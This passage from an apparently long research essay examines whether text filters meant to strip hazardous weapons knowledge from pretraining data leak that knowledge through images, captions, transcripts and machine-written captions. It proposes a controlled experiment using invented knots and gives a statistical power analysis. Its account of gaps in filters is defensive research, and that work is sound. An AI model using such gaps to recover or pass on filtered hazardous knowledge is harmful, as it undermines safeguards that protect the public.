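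Transfer is less uncertain in one respect because there are experiments on it, but a transfer rate near zero would settle the question whatever the hazardous share is. The hazardous share is probably the larger uncertainty for a name that goes with a familiar appearance, while transfer probably matters more for an unwritten detail of a procedure, which is closer to what a text filter is meant to protect.

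The uncertainty is different for proxy knowledge, because harmless biology is much more common than weapons know-how. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged over 8% of pretraining documents. If images of the same broad subject made up a fiftieth of that share among visual tokens, they would exceed the 0.16% in the estimate. Unfiltered images could therefore substantially raise a model's score on proxy questions even if they contained hardly any hazardous know-how.

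## What text filters catch in visual data, and what image filters could add

A text filter can remove hazardous images without analyzing them, because most images come with text and the filter may discard both together. How many it removes depends on what the text says and how much the developer discards when the filter flags it. A filter that also checks the images could remove some of the hazardous ones that the text filter misses.

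### Captions, transcripts and scanned pages

Suppose two websites publish the same photograph of a half-tied climbing knot. One caption gives the knot's name and the strand the free end passes under, so the text filter flags it and discards the image-caption pair. The other caption is just "step 4", so that pair stays in the training data. The filter has removed the more informative pair, but the model still trains on the same photograph.

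A developer could catch the remaining copy by searching for near-duplicates of every photograph the text filter flagged. The search would miss a photograph of the knot from another angle if no similar picture had a revealing caption.

Quality filters also remove some vague captions for reasons unrelated to safety. *Xuanwu* (2026), the report on a multimodal model for content platforms, describes using a simple language model to remove garbled text and low-quality titles. A similar filter might discard "step 4" as uninformative, which would reduce the leak.

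How well a text filter works on narrated video depends heavily on how much of the transcript it scores at once. Suppose a developer cuts a ten-minute video and its transcript into short clips. The speaker names a knot the filter targets in the first minute and ties it in the sixth, saying only "now bring this round here". A filter that scores each clip separately would remove the introduction and keep the demonstration. Scoring the whole transcript and discarding every clip if it fails would remove both, but would also remove a two-hour climbing course because of one knot. Speech recognition also makes errors, probably most often on the rare technical terms that a blocklist depends on.

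A developer can use text recognition to convert the words in scanned pages, slides, screenshots and photographed labels into text, then pass that text to the same filter as any other document. For example, text recognition could have extracted the favourite numbers that Wen and colleagues printed on their training images. If the developer uses it, text recognition addresses much of the concern that names and quantities inside images get past the filter.

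Text filters catch much less in diagrams. If a drawing of a knot has only arrows and the labels "A" and "B", the filter has two letters to score. The filter can still remove the whole page if the surrounding text names the knot, but a drawing alone on a page will pass unless the developer scores the full document.

### Filtering before or after a model writes new captions

Developers who replace web captions with machine-written ones have to decide when to run the text filter. In *IntReal* (2026), a dataset that mixes text and pictures from the web, the developers first filter for image quality and, on some sources, for faces and watermarks. Vision-language models then caption the remaining pictures, and a language model refines the captions. That order makes sense for their purpose because it avoids captioning blurred pictures that they will throw away.

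Filtering before captioning can make the leak of hazardous content worse. Suppose the filter passes the photograph captioned "step 4", and a captioning model then writes "the free end passes under the second loop". The new sentence enters training without going through the text filter. The model being trained might not have been able to put that detail into words from the photograph alone, but it no longer has to, because the detail is now ordinary text that it is trained to predict.

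If the developer runs the filter after captioning, it can catch that sentence and remove the photograph. But a caption such as "a rope on a wooden table" would still pass, even if the original alt-text named the knot. Scoring the alt-text and the new caption together is therefore safer.

The rewriting may also have happened before the developer obtained the data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, starts from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection whose creators had models rewrite existing annotations into longer answers. If the publishers of the original datasets ran a safety filter, it would not have covered those answers.

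### Filters that check both text and images

A developer with one filter for text and another for images can remove a pair if either filter flags it, or only if both do. Let m_T and m_I be the shares of hazardous pairs that the text and image filters miss, and f_T and f_I the shares of harmless pairs they flag. The table assumes the filters' errors are independent and uses invented rates: m_T = 30%, m_I = 20%, f_T = 5% and f_I = 4%.

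| Rule | Hazardous pairs missed | Harmless pairs removed | Hazardous pairs missed when the text gives no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove if either filter flags the pair | m_T × m_I = 6% | f_T + f_I − f_T × f_I = 8.8% | 20% |
| Remove only if both flag it | m_T + m_I − m_T × m_I = 44% | f_T × f_I = 0.2% | 100% |

The last column matters most for visual-only content. When the text gives no hint of the hazard, the text filter always misses it, so the "either" rule catches only what the image filter catches, and the "both" rule catches nothing.

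In their study of representational misalignment, Gideoni and colleagues used the "either" rule to try to remove 15 everyday concepts, such as zebras and toothbrushes, from a vision-language model's paired images and text. They removed a pair if its text contained the concept's name, or if CLIP judged the image similar enough to a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". The image check was meant to catch mistakes such as a zebra captioned as a giraffe. Filtering removed at most 9% of the data.

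The name filter worked fairly well. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the concepts recognised them in 21.5% of test photographs, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on everything. But an early version of the filter looked for "toothbrush" and missed "tooth brush", which left about 20 pairs in the training data, and the model then detected toothbrushes much more often. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately chose simple concepts without synonyms, so a name filter for a technical subject with many terms would presumably miss more.

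Those 20 pairs suggest that even small gaps in filtering could matter, but they don't show that 20 images could teach a model a hazardous technique. The language model already knew what a toothbrush was, so it only had to learn what one looks like. A text-filtered model would also have to learn the technique itself.

Gideoni and colleagues set the similarity threshold by hand. When they tightened it from 0.25 to 0.2 for the large model, the model's recognition of the missing concepts fell by about half, which suggests that the looser setting had let some images through. To tune a filter for hazardous techniques in the same way, a developer would need hazardous images to test it on. CLIP also probably couldn't tell one half-tied knot from another, because its similarity score is better suited to whole objects than to the route of a strand.

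DatologyAI chose the "both" rule because it had a different aim. It was removing test questions from the training data so that a model could not score well by memorising the answers. An image match alone is not enough to identify a test question, because datasets often reuse an image with new questions, which are legitimate training material. A text match alone is not enough either, because a question like "What is the title of this chart?" appears beside thousands of unrelated charts.

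The rule in *20/20 Vision Language Models* therefore removes a training example only if its image has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image and its text contains at least 80% of a test item's short word sequences, typically of four words. For some tests the text was useless, so the developers used only the image and required a similarity of at least 0.995. In total, filtering removed 0.19% of the training data.

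The reasoning about text also applies to hazardous material, because "step 4" appears beside thousands of harmless photographs and a filter that removed every such caption would be very wasteful. The reasoning about images applies less well, because a reused chart becomes acceptable when it is paired with a new question, but the photograph of the half-tied knot shows the same strand whatever question comes with it.

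Neither rule helps when the image and the text each look harmless on their own. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a method for building test cases in which a model has to interpret the picture and the words together to recognise the harm. Separate image and text filters would both give such a pair a low score. A single classifier that takes in the pair could use the rope and the words "step 4" to identify the photograph as part of a set of instructions.

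### What later filtering and unlearning can leave behind

Gideoni and colleagues filtered concepts such as zebras out of their image-text data, but after training, their language model still recognised these concepts in text questions such as "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?" It had learned about them from text before the researchers added vision. DatologyAI likewise acknowledges that its process cannot remove test questions the language model memorised earlier.

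An image filter can therefore supplement text filtering but not replace it. This matters for developers who build an adapter model on someone else's language model, as DatologyAI did with the openly released Qwen3 models. They can filter every image and caption they add, but they have no control over the text used to train the original language model.

A developer who discovers a gap after training might try unlearning instead. Wen and colleagues tested this on models they had taught to name invented people, some from photographs and others from written descriptions. The usual method, which trains a model to get the unwanted examples wrong, damaged general performance too much. They instead continued training with a different name for each person and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell.

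Unlearning with the form in which a model had first learned people's names reduced accuracy by similar proportions on photographs and descriptions. Unlearning with the other form had uneven effects. Models that had learned from photographs lost much of their accuracy on descriptions after unlearning with descriptions, but could still name people from photographs. Models that had learned from descriptions kept more of their accuracy on descriptions after unlearning with photographs.

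In the photograph-trained models, unlearning in text suppressed answers to text-only questions, which is fairly reassuring for such questions. But a developer who tested only those answers would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. In a real model, the developer may also not know whether a fact came from text or images, and so would have to unlearn it in both. The method replaced one name with another, so the results may not apply to techniques that have no obvious replacement.

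Aerni and colleagues likewise found that a safeguard applied in one modality can leave a concept accessible through another.

### What developers say about filtering visual data

Developers' published accounts of filtering mostly name sexual content and personal information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its image generator, describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data. It also describes classifiers that reduce "harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual content involving a minor, but does not mention weapons in this context. The GPT-5 system card refers in similarly general terms to "rigorous filtering" to "mitigate potential risks". Yet OpenAI had already reported using images, audio and video to train the earlier GPT-4o.

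OpenAI does describe safeguards against biological misuse of the image generator, but they apply when someone uses it. A monitoring model checks the images that users upload and those that the generator produces, and blocks any that violate a biological safety policy. On a set of test images, OpenAI found that the monitor had "comparable rates of recall and precision" to its text-based system. Recall is the share of violating images that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

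This suggests that a classifier can recognise some biological hazards in pictures, which is encouraging for image filtering. But the card gives no figures for either rate. Precision would also probably be much lower on training data, where hazardous images are rarer than in a test set.

OpenAI also tested whether the generator could answer biology questions by writing its reasoning and answer inside an image. Its two models stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Amazon has tested hazards with images as input. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes questions in which the model must identify a chemical from a picture of its structure, assess the hazard and decide whether to answer. Both companies tested finished models, and neither test shows what images the developers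 removed from training.

Other developers filter images and video before training, but again for different categories of content. *Xuanwu* describes a safety model that removes sexual "and other violating content", and reports that it removes about 17.2% of one high-risk category of data. The "other" content could include weapons, but a content platform's rules are more likely to cover gun advertisements than technical know-how. Sexual and violent images also tend to be recognisable at a glance, whereas a hazardous technical image might be a diagram or a photograph of someone at a bench.

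Broader sets of safety labels are becoming available. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) labels images, user requests and model answers across 15 categories of harm and 55 subcategories. A developer could train a broader filter on such data, but would still need specialists to decide which technical images are hazardous.

Some developers leave image filtering to the dataset's publisher. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, reports blocking certain web addresses during image downloads to protect the computing centre's network. It states that this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content, and that it otherwise kept the publishers' filtering. If those publishers looked only for nudity, the images have not been checked for anything else.

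According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, mainly so that people can exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. OpenAI has published one for GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these summaries include details about the removal of illegal content. Most photographs of laboratory work are legal, so a developer could presumably complete that part without saying whether it had filtered them.

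As with audits, a developer might filter images for weapons-related content without disclosing it, so the lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that such filters don't exist.

### Filtering images or excluding their sources

Filtering images takes a modest amount of computing. Helff and colleagues' smaller safety classifier would take about 103 days to check every image in *MONET* on a single chip. For 4 billion images, it would need about 3,470 chip-days, or three and a half days on 1,000 chips. A developer could reduce the computing needed by running a quick similarity check first and sending only the suspicious images to the larger classifier, much as text filters use a blocklist before a classifier.

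Filtering video takes more computation than filtering still images. Checking one frame per second of a ten-minute video means processing 600 images, and the classifier may need to compare several frames to recognise a hand movement.

False alarms matter less for a filter than for an audit, because a developer can delete the flagged images. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 4 billion images, the developer would lose 40 million harmless images but keep 99% of the harmless data. All the safety filtering for *MONET* removed only 2.1% of the images.

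A filter can therefore be strict, and even an imperfect one could help a lot. In the earlier example with 10,000 photographs of the knot, 1,000 got past the text filter and gave the model a 63% chance of learning the fact. An image filter that caught 80% of those would leave 200 photographs and lower the chance to about 18%. But the 80% is invented, like the other numbers, and the main uncertainty about this approach is what share of hazardous technical images a real filter would catch.

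The alternative is to exclude whole sources that are likely to contain hazardous images, such as a website of laboratory demonstrations. This takes almost no computation and does not require an image classifier. The choice of exclusion rule can greatly change how much data is lost. *Apertus 1.5* considered two ways to respect websites' opt-outs from AI training when using MINT-1T, a large public collection of web pages with pictures. Keeping only images from websites in a database of crawling permissions would have discarded about 96% of the collection, while removing images from websites on an exclusion list discarded about 2%.

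A list of sources to exclude is the more practical of the two, but it misses copies. If a climbing school's website is on the list, its photograph of the knot may still appear in a travel diary on another site. Applying the list also requires knowing where each image came from. *Apertus 1.5* notes that some datasets record only the service that hosts the image file, or the name of another dataset, so the developers could not apply their website exclusions to those datasets.

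Source exclusion also removes harmless material from the same site, including the climbing school's first-aid lessons. That loss is easiest to justify for small, specialised sources where hazardous images are unusually common. For scanned scientific papers, a developer could instead leave out the page images and train on the parsed text after filtering it, which would lose the diagrams but keep most of the science.

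## The experiment that would decide between the views

No published study appears to have trained a text-filtered model on unfiltered images and then tested its recall with text-only queries. The closest evidence for the leak view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on page images of scientific papers and tested them on text-only benchmarks. Across four models and four benchmarks, training on page images produced better scores every time than training on parsed text from the same papers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen 3.5 scored 79.3% with page images and 76.2% with parsed text. A filter that removed only the parsed text would presumably have achieved little.

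But that experiment had no filter, and both versions trained on the same additional text. The benchmarks mostly test reasoning, so they don't show which facts the models learned from the pages. About half of the gap on GPQA arose because the parsed text lowered the model's score, which was 77.8% without either kind of page.

Li and colleagues controlled the source of each fact much more tightly by using invented facts that appeared only in pictures, but they fine-tuned finished models and did not filter any text. A decisive experiment would combine their control over the facts with a text filter and training from scratch. The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have run.

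### Matched models and invented knots

Researchers would train models that differ only in their text, their visual data and their loss. The text is either complete (T) or filtered (T′). The visual data is unfiltered (V), filtered (V′) or absent (∅). "Unfiltered" means the text filter has checked the captions but nothing has checked the pixels. V′ has a blank in place of every picture of the removed subject, and ∅ has a blank in place of every picture. The captions stay the same, so any difference between V and V′ must come from the pixels.

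Each model with visual data trains either with a loss on text alone or with an added loss on images. That makes ten conditions, eight with visual data and two without.

The main comparison is between V and V′ when the text is filtered. The models trained on complete text show how much knowledge the filter removed, which we need to calculate R, the share of the filter's effect that the images undo. They also show whether unfiltered images add just as much knowledge when the text is complete. If they do, the gain doesn't depend on the filter having removed anything.

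The experiment could use the same models to test two harmless subjects. Medicine is a good first subject because Rathi and Radford have already built a filter and tests for it, and ordinary web images contain a natural amount of medical material. But nobody would know how many images showed any particular medical fact, so the second subject would be 1,000 invented knots, drawn by software and given made-up names.

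At one step of each knot, the free end takes one of four routes, chosen at random so that general knowledge of rope doesn't help. The complete text includes articles that describe the route, and the filtered text omits them. In V, pictures show the route with a caption such as "Velmar hitch, step 3". For the knots, V′ can use the same pictures with a hand covering the crossing. This is better than using blanks because a model trained on V′ then becomes as familiar with the names and the look of the ropes as one trained on V.

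Each knot would appear in 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 different pictures that show the route, with 200 knots at each dose. This range includes the 25 images per fact that Li and colleagues used and the 100 per person that Wen and colleagues used, but here the pictures would be spread across a whole training run. For half of the knots, the caption at the crucial step would give the knot's name. For the other half, it would say only "step 3", and the name would appear only beside a picture of the finished knot. The second half would test whether a model can connect the picture of the step with the picture of the finished knot by their appearance, as the leak view sometimes requires.

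Every model would also train on pictures and full written instructions for 500 other invented knots. Real filters leave related material like this in place, and it helped in Li and colleagues' experiments. Without it, a model might fail simply because it had never learned to describe a rope.

The number of pictures may matter less than their share of the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, image generators trained on 96,000 unsafe images among about 8 million produced unsafe output 20.6% of the time. When the same 96,000 images were among 1 million, the rate was 26.2%. Reducing the dataset from 8 million to 1 million while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% made no significant difference. If recall of facts worked the same way, proponents of the leak view could no longer argue that even rare images are numerous enough to matter in a huge dataset. Recall of a specific fact may depend more on the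 number of pictures than a general tendency does, so it would be worth repeating one condition with the same knot pictures in a visual dataset a tenth of the size.

The models would need about 1.8 billion parameters because Rathi and Radford's smaller models were too weak to show any effect on question benchmarks. Even their models of this size did poorly when trained on ordinary web pages instead of educational ones. At 20 text tokens per parameter and an equal number of visual tokens, each model would train on 72 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run would need about 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Running all ten conditions five times would take about 1.7 times as much computation as training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. That would be expensive for a university group but a small expense for a leading developer.

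### Checking that the models use the pictures

A model could fail to recall the routes because it hardly used the pictures during training. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes a check that replaces each image with a uniform one and measures how much worse the model predicts the accompanying text. For models without a pretrained image encoder, the real image accounted for 30% to 46% of the loss on charts but only 6% to 8% on images of text, even after 40 billion training tokens. Almost all of their improvement on images of text came from learning the language. With a pretrained encoder, the real image's share on images of text was 47%.

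A pretrained encoder would therefore make a negative result more convincing, but one trained on unfiltered captions, as CLIP was, can also supply the knowledge that the filter removed. Gideoni and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their zebra experiment by choosing an encoder trained only to classify images. The invented knots don't have this problem, because no existing encoder was trained on them.

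### What to measure

The main outcome is text-only recall without reference material. Each model is given the name of the knot and must choose which of four routes the free end takes at step 3. In a harder version, it must describe the route without being given options. Models trained with an image loss should answer both directly and after drawing the knot, since drawing first helped in earlier experiments. A model fresh from pretraining may fail only because of the question format, so all the models would first need the same short training in answering unrelated questions. Li and colleagues used 10,000 such examples.

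The second outcome is the model's answers to image queries. The researchers would show it a half-tied knot and ask where the end goes next, to test whether it learned the route at all. If the model succeeded with a picture but failed in words, they could conclude that it had learned the route but not transferred it to text, but they would learn little about transfer if it failed at both.

Image queries need their own baseline, because a model can know a fact from text and still fail when asked about it through an image. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) reports that when researchers edited facts in a model through text, the edits worked 96.0% of the time for text inputs but only 7.4% for images, averaged across four training methods. Training through several kinds of input raised both figures above 99%. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) likewise found that knowledge added in one modality did not readily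 carry over to another. A low image score from the model trained on complete text would therefore not mean that it lacked the fact, so researchers should compare V with V′ on image queries separately.

For models that can draw, matching drawings and answers fact by fact also helps. After some practice with other facts, SenseNova-U1 answered correctly in words for 46% of the facts it drew correctly, compared with 5% of those it drew wrongly. Part of that gap may arise because some categories are easier than others, since Li and colleagues mixed shapes with shirt numbers and book titles. An experiment that used knots and asked only one kind of question would avoid that problem.

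The third outcome is how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match the unfiltered one. For medicine, researchers could count the tokens of medical text required. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their attacks four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training a small set of added ones. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. For the knots, researchers could count how many articles a model needs before it gives the right route, and check whether it needs fewer for knots it has seen in pictures.

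A more revealing version would fine-tune the model only on pictures and descriptions of other knots. This training would contain nothing about the planted routes, so if the model then starts to describe them correctly, it must have learned them from pictures during pretraining.

### Controls for extra training and revealing captions

Adding pictures changes a model in ways unrelated to the removed subject. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data to a fixed 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered scores on language benchmarks. The paper attributes this mostly to the difference between captions and ordinary prose. A comparison between a model with pictures and a plain text model could therefore miss a small leak, because a small general decline could offset it. Comparing V with V′ avoids this problem, because both models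 train on the same captions for the same number of steps. Harmless documents also need to be added to the filtered text so that every model trains on the same amount.

Captions can also reveal a fact that is supposed to be only in the picture. A short caption like "Velmar hitch, step 3" is unlikely to do this, but researchers might want longer machine-written captions to make the data more realistic. *See2Think* (2026) describes a check that could work here. Its developers gave a reasoning model five tries at each question with a written description of the image but not the image itself, and discarded the question if at least three answers were right.

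Researchers would adapt this by supplying each knot's actual training captions instead of a new description. With four options, a model guessing at random would get at least three of five right about 10% of the time, so the check would discard roughly 100 of the 1,000 knots by chance. That is acceptable if it happens before training. The models trained with blank pictures provide a second check, because with filtered text they should score about 25% on the routes. A clearly higher score would mean that something in the text had revealed the answers.

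### Predictions and refuting results

Researchers should decide before training how large a leak matters. The table uses R = 0.2 as an example. "Interval" means the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. All four rows compare models trained on filtered text.

| Measurement | Leak view predicts | Negligible-leak view predicts | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
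| Knot routes in words, text-only loss | Accuracy rises with dose, clearly so by 100 pictures | About 25% at every dose | Against a leak: chance at 1,000 pictures, although image queries succeed. Against poor transfer: a clear rise by 10 or 100 pictures |
| Knot routes in words, image loss | A larger rise, especially after drawing | Accurate drawings, but answers in words near chance | Against a leak: chance even after drawing. Against poor transfer: correct answers in words at low doses |
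| Medical questions in words | R above 0.2 | R close to 0 | Against a leak: the whole interval is below 0.2. Against a negligible leak: the whole interval is above 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning on medical text | The model trained on V needs much less text than the one trained on V′ | Both need about the same | Against a leak: nearly equal amounts. Against a negligible leak: a large saving in every run |

A rise in the first row would not refute the whole negligible-leak view, since someone could accept that models learn facts from pictures and still think that hazardous pictures are too rare to matter. The medical questions test rarity and transfer together, but only for medicine, which is probably far more common in web images than weapons knowledge. A low R for medicine would therefore be stronger evidence for the negligible-leak view than a high R would be for the leak view. This does not hold for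 knowledge that is unusually easy to show and hard to write down, if weapons work involves more of it than medicine does.

The result might also depend on the kind of model and on the captions. If models can state the routes in words only when trained with an image loss, the leak view would hold for models that generate images but not for those that only read them. If models can state the routes only when the caption gives the name, a text filter could prevent much of the leak by removing every caption that contains a listed name, rather than only those that contain two keywords.

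The knots could also test the argument about fragments. A smaller set of knots would have five unknown steps each, and a correct answer would require the full sequence. Guessing would get all five steps right about once in 1,000 attempts (0.25⁵), so even a few fully correct answers would be informative.

### How many questions and runs it would take

The existing biology tests are too short to detect a small leak. When accuracy is near 25%, the standard error of a score on the 1,076 cloze questions in *Deep Ignorance* is

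√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,076) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent models is √2 times that of a single model, or about 1.9 points. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% false-positive rate, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is 5.2 points. With the 868 multiple-choice questions, it would have to be 5.8 points.

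If the unfiltered model scores 50% and the filtered one 25%, 5.2 points corresponds to an R of about 0.2. A smaller leak would often go undetected.

This calculation treats the two models' answers as unrelated, but both models answer the same questions. A paired analysis counts only the questions that exactly one model gets right. If their share is d, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately √(d/n), where n is the number of questions. If the answers were unrelated and both models scored 25%, d would be 37.5% and the standard error would be the same 1.9 points as before. Two models with nearly identical training would probably get more of the same questions right, which would make d smaller and the comparison more precise.

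Pairing does not deal with chance differences between training runs. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds (the starting numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data) will score slightly differently. If σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between such runs and m is the number of runs per condition, the standard error becomes

√(d/n + 2σ²/m).

The table gives the smallest difference detectable with 80% power using 1,076 questions, first ignoring variation between runs and then assuming σ is 1 point.

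| Questions that only one model gets right (d) | No variation between runs | σ = 1 point, one run each | σ = 1 point, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (unrelated answers) | 5.2 points | 6.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 20% | 3.8 points | 5.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 2.7 points | 4.8 points | 3.2 points |

The estimates in the last column are slightly pessimistic because they ignore that lucky guesses also average out over five runs, and slightly optimistic because they assume that researchers know σ exactly. With one run per model, adding questions could not bring the detectable difference below about 4 points. A paired test on two single runs could also find a real difference between the models that the pictures did not cause.

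There is little evidence on how large σ would be. A second seed in *No Safe Dose* reproduced the rates of unsafe images to within 0.4 points, but those models generated images rather than answering questions. Aerni and colleagues used three seeds for their controlled experiments, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used a single seed throughout. Researchers could estimate σ from a few low-compute runs of one condition before committing to the full design.

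Comparing knots within the same model avoids some of this noise. With 200 knots per dose, researchers could detect a difference of about 12 points between two doses in a single run, which would be enough for an effect as large as the one SenseNova-U1 showed on badge shapes. If they rotated the doses over five runs, so that every knot appeared once at each dose, they could detect a difference of about 5 points.

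Testing more facts would help more than adding wordings of the same question. Gideoni and colleagues had about 100 test photographs for each of their 15 concepts, but some concepts were much easier than others, so the 95% interval around their 21.5% detection rate still ran from 11.9% to 32.8%.

A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't show that the leak is negligible. If the filter effect were 25 points and the standard error 1.9, a measured leak of zero would still be compatible with an R of up to about 0.15. That would rule out the example threshold of 0.2, but not a threshold of 0.1.

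### Cheaper partial tests

The least compute-intensive experiment with a real text filter would be to attach an image encoder to one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a suitable two-stage recipe. The first stage trains only the layer between the encoder and the language model. The second also trains the language model, while the encoder stays frozen. Researchers would train one version with biology pictures and another with those pictures blanked, then compare their text-only scores on the biology questions. Training on 10 billion tokens would take less than 2% of the computation used for the original model.

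Any change in the answers to text-only queries during the first stage would indicate a testing error, so that stage also checks the method without extra work. The researchers would have to run the original text filter on the new captions. Otherwise, the captions could restore the missing biology through text, and the researchers could mistake this for a leak from images.

This test could show that a leak is possible, but a negative result would not rule out a leak in models trained on images from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that models which receive images late rely more on what they have already learned from language and improve less at vision. Only one model has been released for each version of the filter, so repeated runs could measure variation in the visual training but not in the original pretraining.

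Testing an existing language model before and after its developer adds vision would take even fewer resources, and it needs no training if both versions are public. Researchers could ask about things that people see often but rarely write down, and check whether the version with vision answers better. Average loss on text would not be a good measure, since a few new facts would barely change it. But visual training usually comes with new text, which might account for any improvement. The original model has also already learned whatever its unfiltered text contained, so there is little missing knowledge for the images to restore.

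The third partial test is an audit of the visual data, which would need specialists but no model training. The specialists would count the images in a random sample that show something about the subject that their captions omit. If they found none in a sample of n images, the 95% upper limit on the true share would be about 3/n. For 10,000 images the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 1.2 million such images in a dataset of 4 billion. Lowering that number to about 1,200 would take a sample of 10 million, too many for people to check without a classifier.

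An audit would be most useful alongside the results for the knots, because it cannot show whether a model would learn anything from the images it finds. If models needed 100 pictures to learn a route and an audit found that most relevant facts appeared in only two or three pictures, the negligible-leak view would look strong even though transfer was real. The comparison would still be rough, because photographs of real laboratory work are messier than software drawings of rope, and a model might need many more of them.
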